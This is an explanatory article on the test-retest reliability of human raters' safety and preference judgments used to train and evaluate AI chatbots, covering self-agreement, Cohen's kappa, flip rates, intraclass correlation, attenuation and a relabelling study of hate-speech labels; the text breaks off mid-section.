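# Test-retest reliability of human safety and preference judgments

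## What it means to ask the same rater twice

Test-retest reliability is how closely a person's judgments of the same items match on two occasions. In AI, these people are raters, who label, score or compare the outputs of AI systems. Developers use their judgments to train and test those systems. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take a second sleeping tablet when the first has not worked. The chatbot gives the maximum dose on the packet and suggests ringing a pharmacist. A rater marks this answer harmful. Three weeks later, the same rater sees the identical question and answer in a new batch and marks the answer acceptable.

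*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case from real data. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one rater saw the same exchange three times, in which the user types "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. The rater scored it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. This case is extreme because a greeting gives a rater very little to have a view about. The sleeping-tablet answer gives a rater something to weigh, and a careful person could choose either label, so the changed label is harder to attribute to carelessness.

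### Where the judgments go

Developers can use such judgments to train a chatbot. A rater sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one, and the prompt, the answers and the choice together make up a preference pair. Developers use a large collection of these pairs to build a reward model, a second model that scores an answer to a prompt. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that raters chose score higher than the answers they rejected. Developers can then score any number of new answers without asking raters, and they tune the chatbot towards answers that score well.

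This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps: raters rank outputs, developers combine the rankings where several raters saw the same output, the combined rankings are used to train a reward model, and the reward model guides the adjustment of the language model. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the ranked pairs, without a reward model, but they depend just as much on the raters' choices.

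Raters also label single answers as safe or unsafe, and those labels can be used to calculate a harm rate, the share of a model's outputs that raters judge harmful or in breach of a policy. In much recent safety work, though, another AI model judges the answers, and human labels are used to check its verdicts. Every harm rate in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) comes from an automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose verdicts matched human labels on 93% of a sample of 200 answers. In 13 of the 14 mismatches, the judge passed an answer that people had flagged as unsafe, and the paper concludes that its harm rates are slight underestimates. That conclusion assumes that raters would give the same labels again. If they changed even 5% of them, ten labels would be different, compared with 14 mismatches in total.

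Checks of this sort are now common. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) validated the automated judge in *DailySafe*, a benchmark of safety in everyday advice, against human judgments of 300 conversations. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic compared an automated testing tool's results with labels they had made by hand.

### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

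The vocabulary for describing rater reliability comes from content analysis, a branch of communication research in which people sort texts into categories. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a text-labelling program, Krippendorff distinguishes three properties that people treat as one when they casually call labels "reliable".

Stability is how consistently one rater labels the same items at different times. For example, a rater might label ten chatbot answers in March and the same ten in April, and give eight of them the same label both times.

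Reproducibility concerns different raters. A colleague works alone from the same written instructions and labels the same ten answers, and the two raters match on seven. (Krippendorff also uses the word replicability.)

Accuracy is how closely a rater's labels match a trusted standard. The team that wrote the safety policy decided the correct label for each of the ten answers, and the rater's March labels match theirs on six.

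Of stability, reproducibility and accuracy, Krippendorff ranks stability as the weakest evidence and accuracy as the strongest. But testing accuracy requires a trusted standard, which is rarely available, and a standard that covered every item would make raters unnecessary. He therefore recommends measuring reproducibility. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) give similar advice in an earlier paper, *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, where they call reproducibility arguably the strongest kind of reliability and the most feasible to test.

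Stability comes last because a rater can be perfectly stable and wrong. Suppose the policy allows a chatbot to repeat the dose printed on a medicine packet, but a rater has misread the policy and believes that any mention of a dose breaches it. This rater will mark every such answer harmful in March and again in April. On those answers, the rater's self-agreement, which is the share of repeated items a rater labels the same way both times, is 100%, and accuracy is zero.

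Two raters can each be consistent over time and still disagree with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each may apply their own reading consistently for months, and they will still choose different answers.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of paired model responses on a five-point scale. When they scored the same pairs again after a substantial delay, every repeat score fell within one point of the original. Agreement between raters about similarity of meaning was only 0.329 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The raters may have been individually consistent but had different notions of similarity. The results fit this explanation but don't prove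 it, because they use different measures and one point out of five is a generous margin.

Stability still matters for the other two properties, reproducibility and accuracy. If a rater calls an answer harmful in March and acceptable in April, at least one of those labels is wrong by any standard that did not change in between. Amidei (2020) states more generally in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* that low self-agreement damages both.

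### The basic retest

The standard way to measure stability is to have raters judge a set of items, wait for some period (the retest interval), and then have each rater judge a sample of those items again. The researcher presents the sample in a new order, hides the earlier judgments, and keeps the instructions and scale the same. The researcher then compares each rater's second judgment of an item with that rater's first.

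When researchers repeat a preference pair, they should also swap the positions of the two answers, because otherwise a rater who habitually picks the answer on the left will look wholly consistent. The similarity study made this swap in its repeated pairs.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest of preference judgments. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, where only one answer drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The sample is small, but the participants had asked the questions themselves, so unfamiliarity with the subject matter is unlikely to explain the changes.

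A retest can also show that one part of a judgment is steadier than another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story, then repeat the task months later. In every myth, the reader put the boundaries in much the same places both times but labeled the segments differently.

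Comparing a rater's two answers cannot by itself explain why they differ. Ghafouri and colleagues list several possibilities. The rater may have had no view and answered only because the task required it, or may have formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out that day. The rater may also have misread the item, or may have a real opinion that has not yet settled. The first possibility has a long history in survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly when interviewers asked them again, and many of those people seem to have had no opinion to report.

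Amidei notes that retests take time and money and, following Krippendorff, that longer work makes raters more careless, more easily distracted and more inclined to relax their standards when tired. A retest can therefore cause some of the instability it measures.

Amidei proposed a check that needs only one session. Someone who prefers answer A to B, and B to C, should prefer A to C, and a rater who often breaks this rule is inconsistent. The check is weak for ordinary preference pairs. Three answers with no ties allow eight patterns of choice, six of which follow the rule, so a rater choosing at random passes 75% of the time. Amidei accepts that the measure does not suit such data. It would also miss a rater whose standard changed over three weeks, as long as each day's choices were consistent with one another.

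### Why agreement between raters is no substitute

Most projects that check their labels measure inter-rater agreement, the extent to which different raters give the same item the same label. Krippendorff points out that measures of reproducibility like this combine each rater's own inconsistency and the differences between raters into one number. Inter-rater agreement is therefore affected by how stable each rater's labels are, but doesn't measure that stability separately.

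Inter-rater agreement alone can't show whether raters hold different standards or apply a shared one inconsistently. Suppose two raters label 100 answers harmful or acceptable and match on 82. Each might repeat every label exactly on a retest, in which case the 18 mismatches come from different standards. Or they might share a standard, with each departing from it at random on one judgment in ten. On average, both would then follow the standard on 81 answers and both depart from it on one, which also gives 82 matches. A retest would distinguish the two cases, because self-agreement would be 100% for the raters with different standards and about 82% for the inconsistent ones.

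If raters share a standard but make random mistakes, collecting more judgments helps, because a majority vote will tend to recover the label they share. If they hold different standards, a vote only shows which standard is more common in that pool, and the developer has to rewrite the instructions or decide whose view should count.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, turned this reasoning into a grid for reading the two measures side by side.

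| | Low inter-rater agreement | High inter-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-agreement** | Raters hold different but settled views | The item is straightforward |
| **Low self-agreement** | The item is ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor | Systematic errors, or a change of values across the whole group |

The bottom right cell should be rare, because raters who keep changing their minds will seldom match one another except by luck. Abercrombie and colleagues allow for one exception, in which a public event such as the #MeToo movement changes a whole population's sense of what is offensive over a long interval. Raters would then agree with one another on both dates but disagree with their own earlier judgments, and comparing their judgments on a single day would not reveal the change.

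The grid is so far only a sensible aid to interpretation. When two researchers sorted items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories did not correspond to the agreement figures, and the two had trouble agreeing on how to sort the items.

High agreement between raters can also mislead when the material they rate is unrealistic. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, considers raters who score an AI agent's interactions with simulated customers. If the simulation misrepresents how real customers speak, the raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. A retest would not reveal the problem either, because the same raters could give the same distorted material the same scores a month later.

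### How seldom anyone checks

Abercrombie and colleagues also counted how often researchers report self-agreement. On 14 September 2022 they searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, which then listed more than 80,000 papers. The search returned 138 publications. They removed duplicates, papers that used the search terms in another sense, and papers without repeated human labels. This left 56 papers, under 0.07% of the archive.

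The percentage somewhat overstates the neglect because, as Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge, many papers in the archive involve no human labelling. A keyword search will also have missed papers that repeated items but described it in other words. Even allowing generously for both, 56 is a tiny number for a field that relies on labelled text. More than half of the 56 concern machine translation, mostly people scoring the quality of translations, and only one deals with abusive language, the subject closest to safety labelling.

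Even among those papers, fifteen give too little information to work out the retest interval. Most of the others repeated the items within a single session, when raters may remember their first answers, and the rest waited anything from a few minutes to a year. Two studies deliberately varied the interval, one between minutes and days and the other between a week and a month, and in both self-agreement fell as the interval grew. A self-agreement figure without an interval is therefore hard to interpret. Where the papers gave a reason for repeating items, it was usually quality control, and none mentioned that a changed label might be informative. Abercrombie and colleagues ran a small retest alongside their review, in which raters changed about a quarter of their labels after two weeks.

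The count is now four years old, and several of the retests described above date from 2026, but routine practice seems to have changed less. Coyne identifies two main ways for developers to validate their raters' work: agreement with "gold" labels that the designers supply, which corresponds to accuracy, and agreement among the raters, which corresponds to reproducibility. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists better instructions and more human judgments per answer among possible improvements, but not a second judgment from the same person. Caban surveyed a hand-picked sample of 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement even between different raters.

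Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM for their analysis partly because it contains repeated items. They observe that in more widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Nobody can calculate self-agreement from such data afterwards, so a developer who wants to measure it has to plan the repeats before labelling starts.

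## How self-agreement is measured and what it implies

In a retest, the same rater labels each item twice. Suppose a rater marks 200 chatbot answers as harmful or acceptable in March and labels the same 200 again in April. Each answer then falls into one of four cells in a table: harmful both times, acceptable both times, harmful then acceptable, or acceptable then harmful.

| | April: harmful | April: acceptable | March total |
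|---|---|---|---|
| **March: harmful** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **March: acceptable** | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| **April total** | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The rater gave the same label both times to 80 + 100 = 180 answers, so self-agreement is 90%.

This percentage depends heavily on how many labels the rater can choose from. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one person sorted camera frames into five classes, mostly levels of visibility, in May and relabelled 232 of them in August. 46% kept the same label. Among the 161 frames that received a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one class of the original and 89% stayed on the same side of a good/poor split. The same rater consistency may therefore produce 46% self-agreement with five classes and 89% with two.

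Cohen's kappa tries to allow for this by subtracting the matches that would occur by chance. The rater called 45% of the answers harmful in March and 45% in April. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be "harmful" for 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of answers and both "acceptable" for 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%, a total of 50.5%. Kappa compares the agreement above that level with the most there could be:

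kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, chance-corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.80. A rater who repeats every label scores 1, and a rater whose two sets of labels match only as often as chance predicts scores 0.

### Rare labels and kappa

Now suppose the same rater labels a batch in which harmful answers are rare.

| | April: harmful | April: acceptable | March total |
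|---|---|---|---|
| **March: harmful** | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| **March: acceptable** | 10 | 176 | 186 |
| **April total** | 14 | 186 | 200 |

Self-agreement is again 90%. But a rater who calls 93% of answers acceptable on each occasion would give the same judgment on 87% of them by chance, so kappa drops to 0.23.

Real data show the same effect. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether the dogs were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of the 60 eyes, yet kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When the researchers rearranged the 53 matches so that about half were passes and half were failures, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa can also fall below zero when most labels match. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out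 in *Rating Roulette* that if one label makes up 95% of the data, chance agreement is 90.5%, so two sets of labels that match on 90% of items do slightly worse than chance.

Statisticians often call this a paradox, and several have proposed replacements for kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) compared a number of them in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* and preferred the B-statistic, which stays closer to raw agreement when labels are unbalanced. Another replacement, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the observed agreement minus one. It equals 0.80 for both batches of chatbot answers. Because it only rescales raw agreement, it leaves out the same information.

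The low kappa in the second batch reflects a real weakness. Of the 14 answers the rater marked harmful in March, only four got that label again in April. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each label, which makes the weakness plain. For the harmful label, agreement is twice the number of answers marked harmful both times, divided by the total number of harmful labels on the two occasions. In the second batch, this is 8/28, or 29%, compared with 95% for the acceptable label. In the first batch, the figures are 89% and 91%. For someone deciding whether to act on a "harmful" label, the 29% is more useful than the overall agreement of 90% or the kappa of 0.23.

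Kappa can also rise when a rater's overall standard shifts, a flaw that matters especially for retests. Shankar and Bangdiwala give examples with agreement fixed at 60%. Read as retests, one describes a rater who chooses "yes" for 60 of 100 items on both occasions and gets a kappa of 0.17. In another, the rater chooses "yes" for 60 items on one occasion and 30 on the other, and kappa is 0.26 because the shift lowers the agreement expected by chance. Anyone using kappa for a retest should therefore also compare how many labels changed in each direction. In both batches of chatbot answers, ten changes went each way, so the rater had not become stricter or more lenient overall.

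### From self-agreement to a flip rate

Developers are likely to want to know how far to trust a single label, which neither percentage agreement nor kappa directly measures. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, derive a measure of this from retests. They imagine a rater labelling the same item attentively many times, with no memory of earlier attempts. The rater's most frequent label is the dominant label (they call it the primary label), and the flip rate, f, is the probability that any one judgment differs from it.

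With two possible labels, a rater can match an earlier judgment in two ways. Both judgments may be the dominant label, which has probability (1 − f)², or both may be flips, which has probability f². If the two judgments are independent given the item, self-agreement a is the sum of these:

a = (1 − f)² + f² = 1 − 2f(1 − f)

Solving for f gives:

f = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

A rater with 75% self-agreement has a flip rate of 0.146. Out of 100 items labeled twice, the rater would change 25 labels, give the dominant label both times to about 73 items, and flip both times on about two. Those double flips look like stable judgments, so the flip rate is a little more than half the share of changed labels.

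The 90% self-agreement in the two batches of chatbot answers corresponds to a flip rate of 5.3%. A rater with that flip rate would, on average, produce the first table if the dominant label was "harmful" for about 89 of the 200 answers, and the second if it was "harmful" for about four. So a change in the mix of answers can lower kappa from 0.80 to 0.23 even when the rater's flip rate stays the same.

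### What happens when some items are harder

The formula assumes that every item has the same flip rate. In practice, a rater will rarely change their judgment of an answer that gives instructions for poisoning someone, but might judge a borderline medical answer differently the second time. Flip rates therefore vary across items, so a self-agreement of 75% is consistent with a range of average flip rates.

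Self-agreement of 75% is consistent with average flip rates from 0.146 to 0.25. The average is 0.146 if every item has the same flip rate. It is 0.25 if half the items are clear and the rater always gives them the same label, while the rater labels the other half at random, with a flip rate of 0.5. In that case, the rater matches on all of the clear items and, by chance, on half of the others, which also gives 75% agreement.

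The average flip rate stays within these limits for any mixture of items. An item with flip rate f has a 2f(1 − f) chance of changing label on a retest, and this chance rises more and more slowly as f goes from 0 to 0.5. Items with different flip rates therefore produce fewer changed labels than if they all had the average rate, so a mixed set needs a higher average to produce the same 25% of changes. That average cannot exceed 0.25, the share of labels that changed, because 2f(1 − f) is always at least f in this range.

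These limits also determine the accuracy ceiling, the best accuracy any predictor can reach against inconsistent labels. A model that predicts one rater's labels does best by giving that rater's dominant label for every item. It is then wrong whenever the rater flips, so its accuracy is one minus the average flip rate. With self-agreement of 75%, the ceiling is 85.4% if all items are equally unstable, and 75% if the rater always labels some items the same way and labels the rest at random.

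| Self-agreement | Average flip rate, equal for all items | Average flip rate, clear cases and coin flips | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 5% | 95% to 97.4% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 10% | 90% to 94.7% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 20% | 80% to 88.7% |
| 75% | 14.6% | 25% | 75% to 85.4% |
| 68% | 20% | 32% | 68% to 80% |

The last row matches the small three-day retest of chatbot preferences described earlier.

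The accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy a model could achieve in predicting a rater's labels, is at least as high as the rater's self-agreement and usually higher. This is because a retest compares two noisy labels, while a perfect predictor's output contains no noise of its own. A model that agrees with a rater more often than the rater agrees with themselves is therefore not necessarily suspicious. This ceiling applies only to predicting one person's labels. It will be lower for a mixed pool of raters, because a single prediction cannot match several raters whose most frequent labels differ.

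In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) model labelling by dividing items into clear cases and ones that people label as if by coin flip. They had a practical reason to take this idea seriously, because some people in their work on metaphor withdrew their own labels when asked to look again after four to eight weeks. They accept that the model is a simplification and that there may be several degrees of difficulty. Most real sets of items probably fall between the two extremes.

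A developer might clean a dataset by discarding every item whose label changed, but how well this works depends on how the inconsistency is spread across items. At 75% self-agreement, 75 of every 100 items remain. If the rater is equally likely to depart from their usual label on every item, about two of those 75 carry a label the rater would usually reject. If instead some items are clear and the rater labels the rest at random, 25 of the 75 received the same label twice by chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman make a similar calculation for two annotators who agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with a kappa of 0.8. About 100 of the 900 matches would be due to chance, and one would have to allow for 125 to be 95% confident.

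A third judgment would not necessarily show which extreme is closer to the truth. With 75% self-agreement, 62.5% of items would get the same label all three times under either one. Four judgments separate the two only slightly, since 53.1% of items would get four identical labels if all had the same flip rate, compared with 56.3% if half were coin flips.

Gordon and colleagues use a method that needs far fewer repeats. They group items by how much raters disagree about them, then estimate a flip rate for each group from the repeated questions that many datasets already include as attention checks. In narrower groups, the items are more alike but there are fewer repeats, so each estimate is less certain.

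### Numerical scores

When raters score answers on a scale from 0 to 100, percentage self-agreement is too strict, since a score of 71 followed by 72 would count as a change. Researchers generally use the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead, which is the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between items.

There are ten common versions of the ICC, and they can give different results. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, recommend one for questionnaires that patients complete twice. With items in place of patients, n items and two occasions, it is:

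ICC = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + MS_error + (2/n) × (MS_occasions − MS_error))

Each MS is a mean square, a measure of spread from the analysis of variance. MS_items reflects how much the items' average scores differ, MS_occasions reflects any overall shift between the two sessions, and MS_error reflects the remaining inconsistency.

An ordinary correlation ignores the shift. Suppose a rater gives five answers scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a month later scores the same answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The correlation is 1.00, even though every score has risen by two points. The mean squares are 5 for items, 10 for occasions and 0 for error, so the ICC is 5 / (5 + 0 + 0.4 × 10) = 0.56. Researchers still often report only the correlation. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care,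 found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores reported only the correlation. None of the studies that used the ICC stated which version.

The ICC falls when the items being rated are similar, a weakness much like kappa's sensitivity to rare labels. If the variance between items is 4 and the error variance is 1, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.80. If the rater is just as consistent but the answers are closer in quality, with a variance of only 1, the ICC is 0.50. Qin and colleagues warn that a low value may reflect a narrow range of scores in the sample rather than a fault in the measure. A developer who retests only borderline answers should expect a low ICC for this reason alone.

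### How noise limits correlations

The theory behind these figures is the true-score model. It treats each score as the sum of a true score and a random error:

score = true score + error

The true score is the average of the scores a rater would give an item if they scored it many times. It is the numerical counterpart of the dominant label, and either can be wrong even if it is perfectly stable.

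Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. If the errors on two occasions are unrelated and equally large, the two sets of scores correlate only because of the true scores, and their correlation equals the reliability.

The same reasoning limits how well human scores can correlate with anything else. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, then:

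observed correlation = correlation between true scores × √(r₁ × r₂)

Random measurement error lowers the observed correlation between two sets of scores, an effect psychologists call attenuation. For sets with reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the observed correlation cannot be expected to exceed √(r₁ × r₂), because the correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1. If human scores have a reliability of 0.65, even a perfect measure of the same quality would correlate with them at only √0.65, or about 0.81. An automated judge with a reliability of 0.90 could reach about 0.76.

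Researchers can raise this cap by averaging repeated scores. The true score stays the same in every repeat, while independent errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k scores, each with reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a reliability of 0.65 for one occasion, averaging two occasions raises reliability to 1.30 / 1.65, or about 0.79, and the cap on the correlation from 0.81 to 0.89. Averaging four raises reliability to 0.88. Each extra occasion adds less, and the gain depends on the errors being independent, which is easier to ensure for software than for people. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), an AI judge scored each of 20 solutions in five independent runs. The ICC was 0.748 for one run and 0.937 for the average of five, as the formula predicts. Averaging will improve reliability less when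 a person remembers their earlier scores.

The cap on a perfect predictor can be well above the level a typical human reaches. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses fluency scores from 80 raters who judged the speech of language learners. The average of the 80 had a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect model could correlate with it at 0.99. A single rater had a reliability of only 0.371, which gives an expected correlation with the average of √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60, close to the 0.62 that the researchers measured directly. These reliabilities come from agreement between raters, but the same arithmetic applies to repeated occasions. A model that reaches 0.70 on such a task has beaten the typical rater but is still well below the cap.

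Noise in human ratings weakens their correlation with a judge's scores, an effect called attenuation, so even a good judge can look useless. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tests AI judges against workers' ratings, averaged for each occupation. When the researchers repeatedly split the raters into random halves, the two halves' averages had a median correlation of 0.049. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.093 for the full set of raters, which caps a judge's correlation with their averages at about 0.30. The reported interval for the split-half correlation, 0.010 to 0.087, corresponds to caps from about 0.14 to 0.40. The researchers also warn that the calculation mixes differences between raters with differences between tasks, and cannot replace repeated ratings of the same response.

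Some researchers use the attenuation formula in reverse to estimate what correlations would be without noise. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), for example, divides observed correlations by √(r₁ × r₂). The correction is modest when both reliabilities are high, but when one is 0.09, it more than triples the observed correlation, along with any error in it. The correction also requires knowing the reliabilities, and *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) notes that studies of how safe streets look rarely report the reliability of the human judgments they use as a reference.

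### Lasting disagreement and momentary noise

With several raters, the true-score model needs more parts. Suppose they all score the same answers for helpfulness. The variance in their scores then has four main sources:

- **Item:** some answers are better than others in the eyes of raters generally.
- **Rater:** some raters give higher scores to everything.
- **Rater-by-item:** a particular rater consistently likes a particular answer more than other raters do, perhaps because that rater values brevity.
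- **Occasion:** the same rater scores the same answer differently on another day.

If each rater scores each answer only once, the rater-by-item part of a score is indistinguishable from the occasion part. Suppose a rater gives an answer 80 when the item's average and the rater's usual generosity predict 65. The extra 15 points might reflect a lasting preference or a passing impression. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) has the same limitation with essay scores, where the term for the combination of writer, task and rater also contains all the leftover error.

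A second round of scores separates the two. The table below shows two imaginary groups of raters whose scores have the same total variance, 100.

| | Raters with personal standards | Raters with a shared standard and more noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Item variance** | 40 | 40 |
| **Rater variance** | 10 | 10 |
| **Rater-by-item variance** | 20 | 0 |
| **Occasion variance** | 30 | 50 |
| **Correlation between two raters** | 0.44 | 0.44 |
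| **Correlation of a rater with their own retest** | 0.67 | 0.44 |

A rater's general tendency to score high or low does not affect correlations, so they depend only on the other 90 units of variance. Two different raters share only the item variance, so their scores correlate at 40/90. When the same rater scores the items twice, the two sets of scores also share the rater-by-item variance, which raises the correlation to 60/90 in the first group. The two groups would look identical if each rater scored the items only once.

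Researchers who study first impressions use this design to measure private taste. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) had 60 students rate 200 faces twice, with each student judging a single trait. For attractiveness, trustworthiness and dominance, private taste accounted for about as much variance as taste that the raters shared. If ratings of chatbot answers behave similarly, developers who treat all disagreement as noise discard a good deal of stable information. Averages can conceal private taste, because averaging over many raters cancels out personal preferences as well as errors. Kramer and colleagues cite earlier work in which the average attractiveness rating had a reliability of 0.95 even though private and shared taste contributed equally.

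The rater part is harder to interpret. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* notes that a person who gives high scores throughout may really be more favourable or may just use the scale differently. It counts only the rater-by-item part as personal opinion. A retest cannot distinguish these two kinds of rater, since both would give high scores again.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a similar result for preference pairs. When raters split evenly between two chatbot answers, one round of anonymous choices looks the same in three different cases, however many raters take part. All the raters might be choosing at random, half might firmly prefer each answer, or they might all have no preference and choose only because the form requires it.

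Repeating the question identifies the second case, because raters with firm preferences will make the same choice again, whereas half of those with random preferences or no preference will change theirs. To separate random preferences from no preference, the form has to include an option to decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues also give a simple measure of lasting disagreement, which is the rate at which different raters disagree minus the rate at which the same rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. For the two raters in Section 1 who matched on 82 of 100 answers, this difference is 18 percentage points if they consistently applied different standards and zero if they applied the same standard inconsistently.

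### Memory and changes of mind

All these calculations assume that a rater judges an item afresh each time and that the rater's underlying view stays the same. Memory violates the first assumption and makes raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose a rater remembers and repeats the earlier label for 17% of items and judges the rest afresh. If self-agreement is 75%, agreement on the fresh judgments is only about 70%. The flip rate, if equal for all items, is then 18.5%, not the 14.6% implied by the raw figure. Memory also inflates Saravanan and colleagues' estimate of lasting disagreement, because it lowers the rate at which raters contradict themselves.

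The 17% comes from a survey experiment described in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023). People answered a question, answered several others, and then saw the first one again. After allowing for lucky guesses, the researchers found that about 17% reproduced their answer from memory. That experiment repeated one question within one survey, and memory matters less when there are many items. Pombo and colleagues asked people to rate 75 named images for beauty twice, and also to recall ratings from the names alone. Ratings from memory varied much more than ratings of the images themselves, so memory could have contributed only a little to people's consistency. Across their experiments, memory made a large difference with a single image but changed the variance of repeated ratings by only about 10% with nine or more. A distinctive chatbot answer may be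 easier to remember than a rating on a slider, particularly when the rater only has to recall a choice between two labels.

A real change of opinion, by contrast, makes raters look noisier than they are. If a news story between March and April changes the dominant label for one answer in ten, self-agreement for the rater with a flip rate of 5.3% falls from 90% to 82%. The formula then gives a flip rate of 10%, nearly twice the real one.

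Waiting longer makes people less likely to remember their first answers but gives their opinions more time to change, a trade-off that *Test–retest stability of patient experience items* describes for surveys of doctors' patients. For *Reliability of cancer screening questions from the National Health Interview Survey*, researchers asked people about their past cancer screening and asked again one or three months later. They excluded 6.6% of the one-month group and 17.6% of the three-month group because those people had been screened in the meantime, so their correct answers might have changed. Nobody keeps a similar record of when raters change their opinions of chatbot answers.

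A researcher cannot tell lasting changes of mind from noise using only two occasions. Self-agreement of 75% might come from a rater who flips at random on 14.6% of judgments, or from one who never flips at random but has permanently changed their mind about a quarter of the items. If more labels changed in one direction than the other, that would show that the rater had become stricter or more lenient overall, but not which individual labels had changed for good.

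A third session in May can distinguish these two raters. The one who flips at random will again match 75% of their labels from the previous session, while the one who changed their mind and kept the new view will match all of their April labels.

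## Relabelling experiments in content moderation and other text annotation

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023) reports the fullest retest of a content moderation judgment, in this case about hate speech. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran recruited 30 native German speakers with fluent English through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person labelled 96 online comments as hateful or not hateful, 48 in English and 48 in German. The comments came from the Fox News website around 2016, and many concerned the Black Lives Matter protests or the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Expert translators wrote the German versions and tried to preserve the strength of any abuse.

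The raters received only a one-sentence definition of hateful speech, an example of each label, and advice to pick the more likely label if unsure. The researchers kept the instructions short because they wanted the raters' own views.

The raters labelled the same comments again two to eight weeks later. Half the comments appeared in the same language as before and half in the other language, and the researchers shuffled the order of the two response options. Each session included four blatant examples of hate speech as attention checks. Of the 28 people who finished both sessions, 22 labelled every check as hateful, and the published results cover only those 22.

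The raters' self-agreement averaged 74.5%, with a kappa of 0.49. That implies an average flip rate between about 15% and 25.5%, depending on how much flip rates vary from comment to comment. Raters disagreed with one another on 35.8% of labels and with their own earlier labels on 25.5%. By the measure that Saravanan and colleagues propose, only the difference, about 10 percentage points, is lasting disagreement between people. A single round of labelling would have greatly overstated how much these raters' opinions differed.

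Self-agreement was 76.9% for comments that changed language and 72.3% for those that did not. The researchers had expected the reverse, because people tend to find swearwords weaker in a second language. Differences between the two sets of comments could easily produce a gap of that size, and eight of the 22 raters showed the opposite pattern. Still, the result suggests that raters did not rely much on memory of the exact wording, which translation would have changed.

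Majority votes were more consistent than individual labels. The majority label was the same in both sessions for 88.4% of comments, with a kappa of 0.77. Pooling the 22 raters helped much less than it would have if they had shared a standard. If three raters had the same usual label for each comment, and each independently gave the other label 15% of the time, their majority would differ from the usual label on about 6% of comments, and the majorities from two sessions would match on 89%. The 22 raters' majority was no more consistent than that, presumably because some comments split them almost evenly, so a few changed labels could reverse the majority.

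### The rater who matched 20% of the time

Individual self-agreement ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest figure is far below chance. Coin tosses would match about 48 of the rater's 96 earlier labels, but this rater matched about 19, nearly six standard deviations fewer. Something systematic must have differed between the two sessions.

Two behaviours could produce self-agreement far below 50%, but the attention checks should have caught both. A rater who clicked by position without reading, always choosing the upper option for example, would have very low self-agreement if the shuffled options had mostly swapped places between sessions. If the options appeared in random order, that rater would have had a 1 in 256 chance of passing all eight checks. A rater who misread the form in one session and reversed every label would also score far below 50%, but would have called that session's hate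 speech harmless.

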